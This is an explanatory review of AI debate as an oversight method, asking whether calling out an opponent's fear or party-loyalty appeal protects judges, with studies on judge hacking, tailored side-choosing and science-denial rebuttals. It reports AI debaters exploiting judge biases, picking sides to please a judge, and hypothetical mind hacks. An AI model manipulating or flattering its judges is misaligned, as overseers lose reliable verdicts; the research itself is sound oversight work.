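# Calling out an opponent's manipulative appeal as a defense in AI debate

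## AI debate, manipulative appeals and the reply that names them

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, human or AI, picks the winner. AI safety researchers study it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. A judge who could not work out the answer alone may still recognize which of the two arguments withstands criticism. This works only if the judge responds to reasons. A debater can instead try to win with an emotional appeal, which seeks agreement by arousing fear, anger, pity or pride, or an identity appeal, which presents a position as the one that the judge's own party or group holds. An emotional appeal is manipulative when the feeling replaces reasons or distorts them.

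The other debater can respond with a call-out, a statement telling the judge that the opponent's appeal is manipulative. Nobody appears to have run an AI debate experiment that isolates the effect of call-outs, so the evidence comes from related settings: public debates with science deniers, election campaigns, corrections of false claims, advance warnings about emotional tactics, and warnings to people who are talking with a manipulative AI. Whether call-outs work matters now because AI systems moved people's views on British policy issues 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

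### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. Training uses self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself, a method that has produced very strong Go programs.

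In their example, two agents debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents have narrowed the debate to the point that decides the choice, so the judge has to understand only that point and doesn't need a list of each place's merits.

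In the mathematical idealization, debate lets a weak judge decide harder problems. A judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computations can handle problems in the class NP by checking one agent's proposed answer. The same judge, watching two perfect debaters, can handle everything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that computer scientists believe is larger. But the idealized judge makes no errors, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem does not cover a judge whom a debater can frighten into making one.

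Whether debate works with real judges depends heavily on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats this as an empirical question and illustrates it with a small game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice, who is honest, says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim the animal is a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the small area she has marked. Each new lie has to fit more facts, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. In informal play, the three researchers behind the paper found it extremely difficult to lie.

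Irving and colleagues write that debate works only if the context the agents reveal, such as a pixel of an image, cannot itself be a lie; two agents cannot usefully debate a coin flip if nobody ever shows the coin. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) model debate mathematically and leave out lies about basic facts for a related reason. If the opponent can point out a lie, and the judge can then test and penalize it, a debater gains nothing by lying. A call-out therefore deters lying only if the judge also has a way to test the claim, which the call-out does not itself supply.

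### Biased judges in the original proposal

Irving and colleagues raise one worry under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both agents accept but the judge does not. Because a debate follows a single line of argument, Bob may never convince the judge. The underlying weakness is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by how well it fits one's prior beliefs rather than by its logic. Irving and colleagues list remedies that include a majority vote among several judges, more weight for better judges, different instructions, and training. They also suggest that it may be enough to know which questions people cannot judge with confidence.

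Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to try to influence judges' belief bias too, which they think would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise. Calling out a manipulative appeal is an attempt to reduce a bias that the opponent is amplifying, so its value depends on the same comparison. Emotion doesn't always increase belief bias. Irving and colleagues cite a finding that, "somewhat counterintuitively", strong negative emotions caused less of it.

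Two of their proposals rely on one player naming the other's manipulation. The first is to instruct the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other player has exposed, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. The second is a defence against what they call a mind hack, in which a misaligned AI manipulates a person into doing something dangerous. They would keep statements so short that the hack needs many of them, which gives the opponent a chance to respond before it is complete. If Alice tries it, Bob can win by pointing out the attempt. They report no test of this defence. It assumes that a judge who has already taken in several manipulative sentences can still take in a warning and will believe it from a rival.

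Under the rules in "AI safety via debate", a debater has to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, whatever else the opponent has argued. But if the opponent makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and the debater shows that the weaker one is misleading, the paper suggests that the judge may still be tempted to believe the convincing one. The paper also notes that a debater who is behind has reason to gamble, since only winning counts, and that misleading statements may be one way to do so. Accusing the opponent of manipulation can also be a gamble, because a debater with no good answer can accuse a fair opponent. The judge then needs some way to tell that accusation from an honest one.

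Later writers have treated the weakness as central. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call it judge hacking when AI systems learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), identifies systematic human error as a weak point for debate, and UK AISI's research agenda on *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention and moral blind spots among the sources of such error.

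Whether a majority vote helps depends on whether the jurors' errors are systematic. Voudouris argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but that pooling their votes can amplify error when they share a bias. An appeal to party loyalty targets a bias that many jurors from that party are likely to share, so adding more of them to the panel may make its verdict less reliable.

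### Why questions of value are harder

Kovařík and Carey compare four things that two AI systems might debate: the solution to a system of equations, a match of Go (in which each move counts as an argument), a restaurant for dinner, and which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. It is easy to establish who won the first two debates, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate, but in the other two, misleading arguments may let "a compelling lie" beat the correct answer. A judge in the immigration debate can check some facts, such as a statute or wage figure that a debater quotes. But the verdict also depends on how much wages should count against, for instance, the reunion of families, which can't be settled by quotation or proof.

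Irving and colleagues had the same doubt. They wrote that one can believe debate works for cats and dogs and still be sceptical about complex moral questions, where the judge may start from a moral sentiment that is wrong. They suggested picking a subject on which people tend to give biased answers unaided, and measuring whether the bias changes as the debate grows from one step to two or three. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, then argued more broadly that alignment depends on the psychology of human rationality, emotion and bias, and that only experiments can resolve the uncertainty. They warned that problems on the human side may appear only in realistic settings, such as conversation about value-laden questions, so tests on simple tasks may miss them.

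Some emotion also belongs in such a debate. A judge who comes to fear a real and likely danger has learned something true about it, and pity for the people a policy would hurt is part of understanding the harm. A judge who ignored every sentence that arouses a feeling would therefore ignore evidence. Party labels are weaker evidence, but a voter who shares a party's priorities and has no time to study an issue can reasonably treat the party's position as a clue. A debater who calls out a manipulative appeal therefore has to claim that the opponent is using feeling or loyalty in place of reasons, not just that the opponent used emotion or mentioned a party. The judge can't verify that claim by checking a single pixel, as in a debate about an image.

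### A running example

A city council is considering switching off half its street lights between midnight and 5 a.m. to save money. In an AI debate on the plan, Bob argues for it and Alice against. The judge is a resident who belongs to one of the city's two main parties. Alice ends her statement with a fear appeal: "Picture your daughter walking home from a late shift with every lamp on the street dark. Who will see her?" She adds a party appeal: "Every council member from your party opposes this plan. It comes from the other side."

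Safety at night is a fair objection to the plan, but Alice hasn't indicated how much more dangerous the streets would become. Her remark about the council encourages the judge to take a side without giving a reason for it.

Bob could just call out the manipulation: "Alice is manipulating you by trying to scare you and by using your party to keep you from thinking it over."

Or he could give a technique rebuttal, which identifies the misleading rhetorical method and explains how it misleads. He might say, "Alice gave you one frightening scene and no figures. A vivid scene makes a danger feel likely whether or not it is. Then she told you which party is on which side, so that agreeing with me would feel disloyal. Neither remark is evidence of how safe the streets would be." A bare call-out leaves out the explanation. Psychologists have tested fuller versions against science deniers.

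A topic rebuttal answers the claim itself with facts or reasons about the subject. "Every second lamp stays lit, and so do all the lamps at bus stops and crossings. The city tried this in four districts for a year, and assaults at night did not rise there." (The trial is as invented as the city.)

To accept the bare call-out, the judge has to trust Bob, who gains if Alice loses and could have said the same words about an opponent who had argued fairly. The technique rebuttal contains a claim that the judge can check against the transcript, that Alice gave no figures, but it leaves open whether the plan is dangerous. The topic rebuttal addresses the danger, provided that the judge can confirm the trial, but does nothing to counter the pull of party loyalty. Bob could combine them, but then an experimenter who saw the verdict move would not know which part had moved it. Bob would also have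 less room to discuss street lights if he spent words on Alice's tactics, and Carro and colleagues told their debaters to stay within 100 words a turn.

### Recognizing, discounting and deciding

A call-out may have three results, none of which guarantees the others. The judge may recognize that Alice tried to frighten people, may give the frightening scene less weight, and may change the verdict from Alice to Bob.

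Someone can recognise a manipulative appeal without discounting it. The resident may grant that the remark about the daughter was a scare tactic and still feel afraid, or may think the tactic fair because the streets really are dangerous. Even if the resident discounts the appeal, the verdict may stay the same because the resident opposed the plan on other grounds all along. A verdict can also change for reasons that have little to do with discounting. Under the instruction that Irving and colleagues proposed, a judge could award Bob the win to punish Alice while still convinced that the plan would get someone hurt. The defence would then look successful in a count of wins but not in a survey of the judge's opinion on street lights.

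*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 30 percent of human judges of AI debates identified the side that used biased rhetoric. Those who did still chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges. This fits the idea that recognizing biased rhetoric leads judges to discount it, though judges who spot it may also differ from the rest in other ways.

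The usual reason to expect one result to lead to the next comes from consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people learn about the goals and tactics of those who try to persuade them, and use that knowledge to cope with later attempts. A shopper who has learned why salesmen say that only two are left in stock hears the remark differently afterwards. On this account, a call-out immediately gives the judge knowledge that might otherwise have come from experience. The judge then sees the remark about the daughter as a tactic, stops treating the fear as information about street lights, and decides on the basis of what remains. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, conclude that the 1994 article has become more important since it was published.

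The model also gives reasons for caution in debate. Friestad and Wright were interested in how people use this knowledge to refine their attitudes towards marketers as well as products. A judge can likewise think worse of Alice without changing their view of the lights. Bob is also trying to persuade the judge, so a judge who knows how debaters behave may hear "that is manipulation" as another tactic.

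A prompt to be suspicious may also affect only some listeners. *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, a study of how people evaluate brands, compared prevention-focused people, who attend to avoiding losses, with promotion-focused people, who attend to gains. Their evaluations did not differ when the manipulative intent was highly salient or not salient at all. Priming suspicion made the promotion-focused people react much like the prevention-focused people. If judges resemble those consumers, a call-out should help most when the tactic is noticeable but not obvious and the judge is not already suspicious.

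### The neutralized share

To say how much of an appeal a reply undoes, an experimenter needs three randomly assigned groups of judges and the percentage in each who side with the debater making the appeal. Let B be that percentage in a baseline debate without the appeal, A the percentage with the appeal, and C the percentage with the appeal followed by the call-out. The neutralized share is

N = (A − C) / (A − B).

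The denominator of N is the support the opponent gained from the appeal, and the numerator is the support it lost because of the call-out. The call-out removes the whole effect of the appeal at N = 1 and none of it at N = 0. A value below 0 means the call-out backfired, leaving the opponent with more support than it had after the appeal alone. A value above 1 means the call-out overcorrected, leaving the opponent with less support than if it had never made the appeal.

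The measure is meaningful only when the appeal worked, meaning A is clearly larger than B. With 400 judges in each group and support near 50 percent, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A 12-point difference is much larger than that error, but a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance, and dividing by it could produce almost any N.

N also cannot show whether judges responded to the manipulation or to the accusation. Suppose Alice loses 6 points when the call-out follows the fear appeal, and also loses 6 points when the same words follow a fair argument. The judges have then learned to distrust whoever is accused. A designer wants discernment, the ability to discount manipulative messages while still crediting fair ones. Measuring it requires a fourth group that hears the call-out without the appeal.

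An average over all judges can also mislead. In the invented figures below, half of the judges belong to the party that Alice invoked.

| Judges | B: no appeal | A: appeal | C: appeal and call-out | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 62 | 56 | 0.5 |
| Members of the party Alice invoked | 50 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 50 | 58 | 46 | 1.5 |

Bob's call-out lowered Alice's score only among judges outside her chosen party. Members of that party gave her 16 extra points for her appeal and took none back after Bob's reply. The other judges gave her 8 extra points, presumably because the dark street frightened them too, and then took away 12, leaving her 4 points below where she would have been without the appeal. Across all judges, she gained an average of 12 points and lost 6, so the call-out halved her gain overall but not in either group.

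The overall N is 0.5, rather than the plain average of 0.75. With groups of equal size, each group's N is weighted by the number of points the appeal gained there, so the party members' 0 counts twice as much as the others' 1.5. For a debate before a single judge, even the weighted average may be the wrong number to use. If the resident who decides about the street lights belongs to the party that Alice invoked, the N that applies is 0.

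## What AI debates have shown about judges with prior beliefs

None of the AI debate experiments described below compared debates with and without a call-out, so none gives a value for N. They do show how much judges with mistaken beliefs change their minds after seeing two AI systems argue. If no reply could change these judges' minds, an accusation of manipulation would probably not change them either.

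### Judges who began with the wrong belief

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many Americans hold strong and opposed beliefs. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half with skeptical ones. The skeptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. In each debate, a judge first rated a claim as true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge could question both but could not open the sources they cited, some of which contained misinformation. After the last round, the judge rated the claim again. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single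 AI argues for an assigned answer, which in this study was wrong about half the time. Each method was used in 448 sessions.

For their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people would have weaker convictions. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. A judge first picked one of two general statements, for instance that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The judge then chose between two specific statements. For aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research and concluded such flights were not viable. The judge chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

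Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could apply what they learned in one debate to another. The debaters had to use arguments consistent with the general belief behind their statement. The experimenters recorded what each judge believed but did not tell the debaters, so the debaters could not aim an appeal at a particular judge. The study collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, but its main comparison is between 92 judges who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant.

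| Judges | Percent correct before and after debate | Percent correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues: skeptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues: all | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026: right general belief | 61.7 → 70.2 | 60.4 → 58.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026: wrong general belief | 20.0 → 44.4 | 37.5 → 34.4 |
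| Carro and colleagues, 2026: all | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's accuracy advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for skeptics. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, but its advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultants misled them. The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy, so skepticism had barely reduced judges' accuracy on these claims. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of overcoming prejudice than the labels "mainstream" and "skeptic" suggest.

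An opposing debater helped judges keep right answers more than it helped them correct wrong ones. Among judges who started out right, 27 to 41 percent gave up their answer after consultancy, compared with 12 to 20 percent after debate, depending on how confident they had been. Judges who started out wrong corrected themselves at rates that did not differ significantly between the two methods. Some of the difference in how many judges kept right answers may come from how the judges were chosen. All 68 took part in consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

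In the 2026 study, 19 of the 92 debate judges moved from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 moved the other way. Judges with the wrong general belief improved most, although they still did worse than chance, and neither group's change was statistically significant by itself. The overall rise of 16 points probably overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate judges started ten points below the consultancy judges, before either group had read an argument, and so had more room to improve. In two further experiments, people read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 points among 127 judges and by 3.8 among 105. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose by about 10 points, from about 48 to 59 percent.

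The final scores alone also don't establish that debate beat consultancy, because they differ by about 9 points with a standard error of nearly 8. The two methods differ more clearly in their effect on confidence. After consultancy, in which one advocate argues unopposed, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while their accuracy slipped. After debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68 and accuracy improved.

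### What the debaters said to each other

Debaters in both experiments criticized their opponents, so some of these gains might have come from calling out manipulative appeals. The instructions make that unlikely in the COVID-19 debates. Rahman and colleagues told debaters to list the biggest flaws in the opposing argument, expose faulty logic and point out claims made without evidence. They did not ask debaters to identify emotional or partisan appeals, and to some extent they allowed such appeals by recommending "persuasive rhetoric" and saying that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty".

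The debaters seldom used that licence. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the persuasive strategies in the transcripts, and counted a strategy as present only when both models found it. Conflicting evidence appeared in 67 percent of debates. Stories, rapport, empathy and appeals to psychological needs were all rare, so even debaters prompted to call out such appeals would have had few to call out. The category closest to a call-out, inconsistencies and fallacies, appeared in 7 to 8 percent of debates and at most 3 percent of consultancies. It is too broad to show how many debaters, if any, accused an opponent of manipulation.

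The opening round that Carro and colleagues published in 2026 follows the same pattern. One debater argues that Concorde carried passengers and American regulators banned supersonic flights over the country, so the ban must have constrained a real market. The other says, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This line is catchy but wrong, and because it is a claim about aircraft, the right answer is a rebuttal on the topic, which the first debater has already given by mentioning Concorde. Neither debater comments on the other's rhetoric, but in a first round neither has read the other's argument.

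### Debaters who know what the judge believes

An opponent who knows the judge's loyalties can choose an appeal that suits them. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier choice, whether AI debaters pick the side they argue to suit the judge. They collected 300 questions without an agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, and asked four AI models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each one five times. They treated each model's most frequent answer as its belief, and kept only the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the wording changed.

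The experimenters then described the judge to a model and asked it to choose a side to defend. They had written each description to clash with the model's own answer. If a model put duty above retribution, for example, they would tell it that the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that the described judge would favour over their own, whether they were to face an opponent or argue alone.

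Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. It had no such personality and was told to stay objective. The experiment therefore shows which side debaters choose, but not whether that choice would have persuaded a vindictive judge. Models were more persuasive to the neutral judge when they defended their own answers. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against the model's answers as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. A judge told to reward the better-made argument may therefore pick a different winner than one told to name the more convincing debater.

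A debater who has to answer an appeal should expect to be arguing for the side the judge disagrees with. If an AI system could choose its role in the street-light debate, and knew that the resident's party opposed the plan, it would probably choose Alice's. Bob would then be calling out the debater the judge already agreed with.

Rahman and colleagues also let debaters adapt their arguments to the judge. They gave AI judges profiles taken from their human participants, which listed age, politics, religion and answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. In one version the debaters also saw the profile and were advised to "use it to your advantage". The judges were right 78.5 percent of the time in that version and 77.3 percent when the debaters had no profile. Knowing the judge's politics evidently did not help the wrong side more than the right one. But both debaters had the profile, so the one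 defending the truth could tailor its case too, and the AI judges were playing conservatives or liberals without any party loyalty of their own.

### The advantage of the last word

A debater can call out an appeal only after it has been made, so speaking order matters. In 2025 Carro and colleagues compared sequential debate, in which the second debater reads the first one's statement before replying in the same round, with simultaneous debate, in which both write at the same time and can respond to each other only in the next round. The second speaker in sequential debates had a significant advantage. That debater gets an extra chance to attack, and the opponent has no turn left to refute the final statement.

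If Bob speaks second, his call-out may succeed partly because it comes last. To test this, an experimenter would have to compare it with another reply in the same position, such as an equally long rebuttal on the topic. If Alice speaks second, she can save the remark about the daughter for her final turn, when Bob can no longer answer it. Simultaneous turns don't solve that problem, because neither debater can respond to anything said in the last round. A debate that relies on call-outs would need to ban new appeals at the end or allow a short reply afterward.

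The direction of order bias depends on the judge. In their 2026 simultaneous debates, Carro and colleagues showed each transcript in both orders and found that three small open models favoured whichever argument came first. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 83 percent of the time when the true side came first and 42 percent when it came second.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested how much later replies in a debate contribute. One AI proposed an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker AI then judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong answers. Removing the rebuttals that followed made no measurable difference. This suggests that one good objection provides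 most of the benefit. It does not show that replies are useless, because the critic's opening statement was itself a reply to the proposed answer.

The two pairings in which the critic did not help may be more relevant to call-outs. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also tended to summarize the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of checking it as a claim. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, judges may also treat a bare call-out as testimony, whereas a technique rebuttal gives them something to check.

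### AI judges with an assigned belief

Training AI through debate would require far more verdicts than people could supply, so AI systems would do much of the judging. The results for such judges are inconsistent. In the COVID-19 debates, Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o with a human profile was more accurate than both the human judges (70.1 percent) and GPT-4o without a profile (69.8 percent). They conclude that judges with humanlike profiles could help supervise advanced AI. But the profile did not make the model's verdicts more like people's. After debates, the model agreed with the human judge of the same claim 66.1 percent of the time with the profile and 67.9 percent without it. The prompts for profiled judges also contained stricter rules about what counted as verified evidence, which could explain some of their higher accuracy.

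Carro and colleagues gave AI judges either the true or the false general belief in their instructions, and found that debate made some models more accurate and others less. Among judges given the false belief, debate raised accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 17.7 to 26.8 percent for GPT-4o, but lowered it from 16.7 to 5.6 percent for GPT-5.2. Results also varied among models without an assigned belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

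Some of this may reflect how different models weighed the prompt's instructions to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the results were weak because debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks and less when the judge has to revise a belief. If that is right, a debater who calls out a manipulative appeal has the harder task, because they are asking the judge to reconsider a feeling or a loyalty without adding any information about street lights.

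### Shared errors, juries and trained debaters

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata examine errors that judges share. Carro and colleagues summarize the paper as showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, arguing that diverse juries may reduce the risk, and calling urgently for solutions.

In the 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues tested that remedy by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and taking a majority vote in each. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it, and to 65.3 percent when more confident members' votes counted for more. Discussing the debate in small groups did not raise accuracy, which stayed at about 62 percent, but participants' confidence kept rising.

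Juries made up of copies of one AI model did worse. When two of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had the false belief, the majority vote was right in 12.1 percent of cases both before and after the debate. Enlarging the juries from three to seven members did not reliably improve results. In seven-member juries that mixed several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Those juries also had varied demographic profiles, so either kind of variety could have produced the gain.

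The debaters in the three studies of prior beliefs followed prompts and had not been trained to win over their judges. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 projects that did train debaters. *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau, reports that training debaters against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate training reduces reward hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, found that debate training led to less reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended, than ordinary training on AI feedback.

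Emotional appeals were rare in the COVID-19 debates, but they may become more common once training rewards debaters for whatever persuades the judge. Likewise, a debater whose judge tends to believe accusations of manipulation will learn to make them, whether or not they are true.

### The missing comparison

In all of these experiments, the change in judges' accuracy reflects the combined effect of everything the opponent said. A judge who changed sides after three rounds had read counterevidence, alternative explanations, attacks on logic and perhaps a remark about tactics. Most of the questions also had a correct answer. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarized subjects because they could not have scored the judges without an agreed answer, and they plan to study such questions separately. People who wrongly think that supersonic aircraft never existed are unlikely to feel disloyal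 to anyone when they change their minds. The moral dilemmas of 2025 are closer to the questions on which fear and loyalty matter, but only an AI model judged them.

The study by Liu and colleagues remains the closest evidence from AI debate, but it can't show whether an opponent's accusation would have led more judges to notice the biased rhetoric, or whether judges would have believed the accusation.

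Researchers could run the missing comparison by slightly changing the design of the 2026 study, in which human judges read debates that the AI systems had already finished. They could add a fear appeal to a transcript, follow it with a call-out in some copies, and leave every other sentence unchanged. The live debates of Rahman and colleagues would suit this less well, because a judge who reads an accusation may ask different questions, which would change the rest of the debate.

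## Naming a science denier's techniques in a public debate

For debates between people, researchers have made part of the comparison that AI debate lacks. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six experiments in which audiences heard or read the arguments of a science denier, someone who rejects a well-established scientific finding and accepts evidence only when it suits that view. An advocate for science then gave a topic rebuttal, a technique rebuttal or both, or did not take part. The experimenters randomly assigned the 1,773 participants to these four versions to measure how well each reply protected an audience.

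### Five techniques for many claims

The idea of splitting a reply into two parts comes from 2016 guidance by the World Health Organization's European office for health officials who face vaccine deniers in public. *Effective Strategies to Counter Science Denialism in Public* (Schmid, 2020) explains the reasoning behind the guidance, which Schmid helped to write. A denier starts with a false claim and uses a rhetorical technique to turn it into an argument. The official can correct the claim, expose the technique, or do both.

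The guidance sorts arguments against vaccination into five topics: the threat of the disease, alternatives to vaccines, effectiveness, safety and trust. It also lists five techniques: citing fake experts, alleging conspiracies, selecting only the findings that suit the denier, misrepresenting facts or reasoning falsely, and expecting the impossible of science. A denier can combine any topic with any technique, which makes 25 kinds of argument, but an official who answers only the techniques needs just five replies. Five replies would also cover the topics, but they would not work in a debate about the climate, where deniers apply the same techniques to new topics. Betsch makes this point in Scientific American's *How to Debate a Science Denier* and adds that rebutting topics requires a speaker to know a great deal of research.

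An AI debater is less likely than a human to lack the relevant facts, but it may not have enough space to rebut every claim separately. If an opponent makes six claims that all rest on cherry-picked evidence, pointing out the cherry-picking once could answer all six.

In theory, the explanation in a technique rebuttal matters because a listener who hears only the correct facts may not see what was wrong with the denier's argument. Schmid and Betsch also draw on the persuasion knowledge model, in which knowing a tactic helps people resist it.

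Exposing a technique often takes knowledge of the topic as well. In the one experiment about climate change, the denier argues that animals can adapt because squirrels in the Yukon now give birth 18 days earlier. The advocate calls this cherry-picking because the denier mentions only one species in one region. To say that with confidence, the advocate has to know how other species are doing. An impossible expectation is easier to expose because the flaw is in the demand itself.

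### What the audience heard

The other five experiments were about a vaccine against dysomeria, an invented disease. In a radio discussion, the denier, Mr Miller, says that people shouldn't be expected to take a vaccine unless it is 100 percent safe. His second argument is a conspiracy theory about the authorities who recommend the vaccine.

The advocate, Mr Smith, answers the first argument with a technique rebuttal. He says that scientists call this an "impossible expectation" and that "science can never guarantee 100% safety for any medical product", including aspirin and heart surgery. In his topic rebuttal, he instead says that official laboratories independently check every batch of the vaccine.

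In the first experiment, 112 students at the University of Erfurt listened to a recording of the discussion, while participants in the other five read it. The second and third experiments had 164 and 201 participants, in samples that matched the German population in age, gender and education. The fourth and sixth had 227 and 921 Americans, recruited online. In the fifth, 148 people recruited through a German mailing list and social media read the climate debate.

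Before and after the discussion, participants stated how likely they were to get vaccinated. In all but the first experiment, they also rated whether vaccination was necessary, beneficial and a good idea. The climate experiment asked equivalent questions about acting against climate change. Schmid and Betsch converted all the answers to scales from 0 to 100.

### How much of the denier's influence each reply removed

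Both kinds of reply helped. The table shows the pooled differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g), with 95 percent confidence intervals. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Technique rebuttal, averaged over replies with and without facts | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41) | 0.31 (0.20 to 0.42) |
| Topic rebuttal, averaged over replies with and without a technique rebuttal | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) | 0.33 (0.24 to 0.43) |
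| Technique rebuttal alone, against no advocate | 0.37 (0.16 to 0.59) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.57) |
| Topic rebuttal alone, against no advocate | 0.24 (−0.08 to 0.56) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.64) |
| Technique rebuttal added to a topic rebuttal | 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) |
| Both replies, against one | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.32) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |

These results also allow a rough estimate of the neutralized share, N. Every group was exposed to the denier, so the baseline is participants' own ratings before the debate, which assumes their views would otherwise have stayed the same. In the fourth experiment, the intention to get vaccinated fell by 12.1 points when nobody answered the denier and by 5.7 points after a technique rebuttal. The rebuttal therefore prevented 6.4 points of the 12.1-point drop, so N is about 0.5. The next table applies the same calculation to all five vaccine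 experiments.

| Experiment | Fall in intention with no reply | N, topic rebuttal | N, technique rebuttal | N, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: German students | 19.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2: German public | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3: German public | 15.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4: Americans | 12.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 6: Americans | 13.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All five, weighted by size | 14.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

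Four of these experiments measured attitudes. In those, the weighted share of the denier's effect that was removed was 0.6 for either rebuttal alone and 0.7 for both. So a technique rebuttal removed roughly two-thirds of the effect, about as much as a topic rebuttal did. Results from single experiments are much less reliable, because each group had only 24 to 64 people in every experiment except the sixth. Technique rebuttals appeared twice as effective as topic rebuttals in the second experiment, while the third suggested the opposite.

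Participants gave all of these ratings immediately after the debate. Those in the third experiment were asked to answer again a week later, but 49 of the 201 dropped out. The dropouts were the people the denier had influenced most in the group that heard no reply, but the people he had influenced least in the group that heard both replies. Schmid and Betsch therefore did not analyse the later answers, and these experiments do not show how long the protection lasts.

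### Giving both replies

The World Health Organization's guidance recommended combining the two replies. Theories of persuasion also gave reasons to expect this to work best, since attentive listeners get a better case and inattentive ones may be impressed by a longer one. But Schmid and Betsch found no detectable benefit from the combination. In the second experiment, it had a better effect on intention than the single replies, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for participants' knowledge and background. In the sixth and largest experiment, intention fell by 2.6 points after the combined reply and by 2.5 after a single one.

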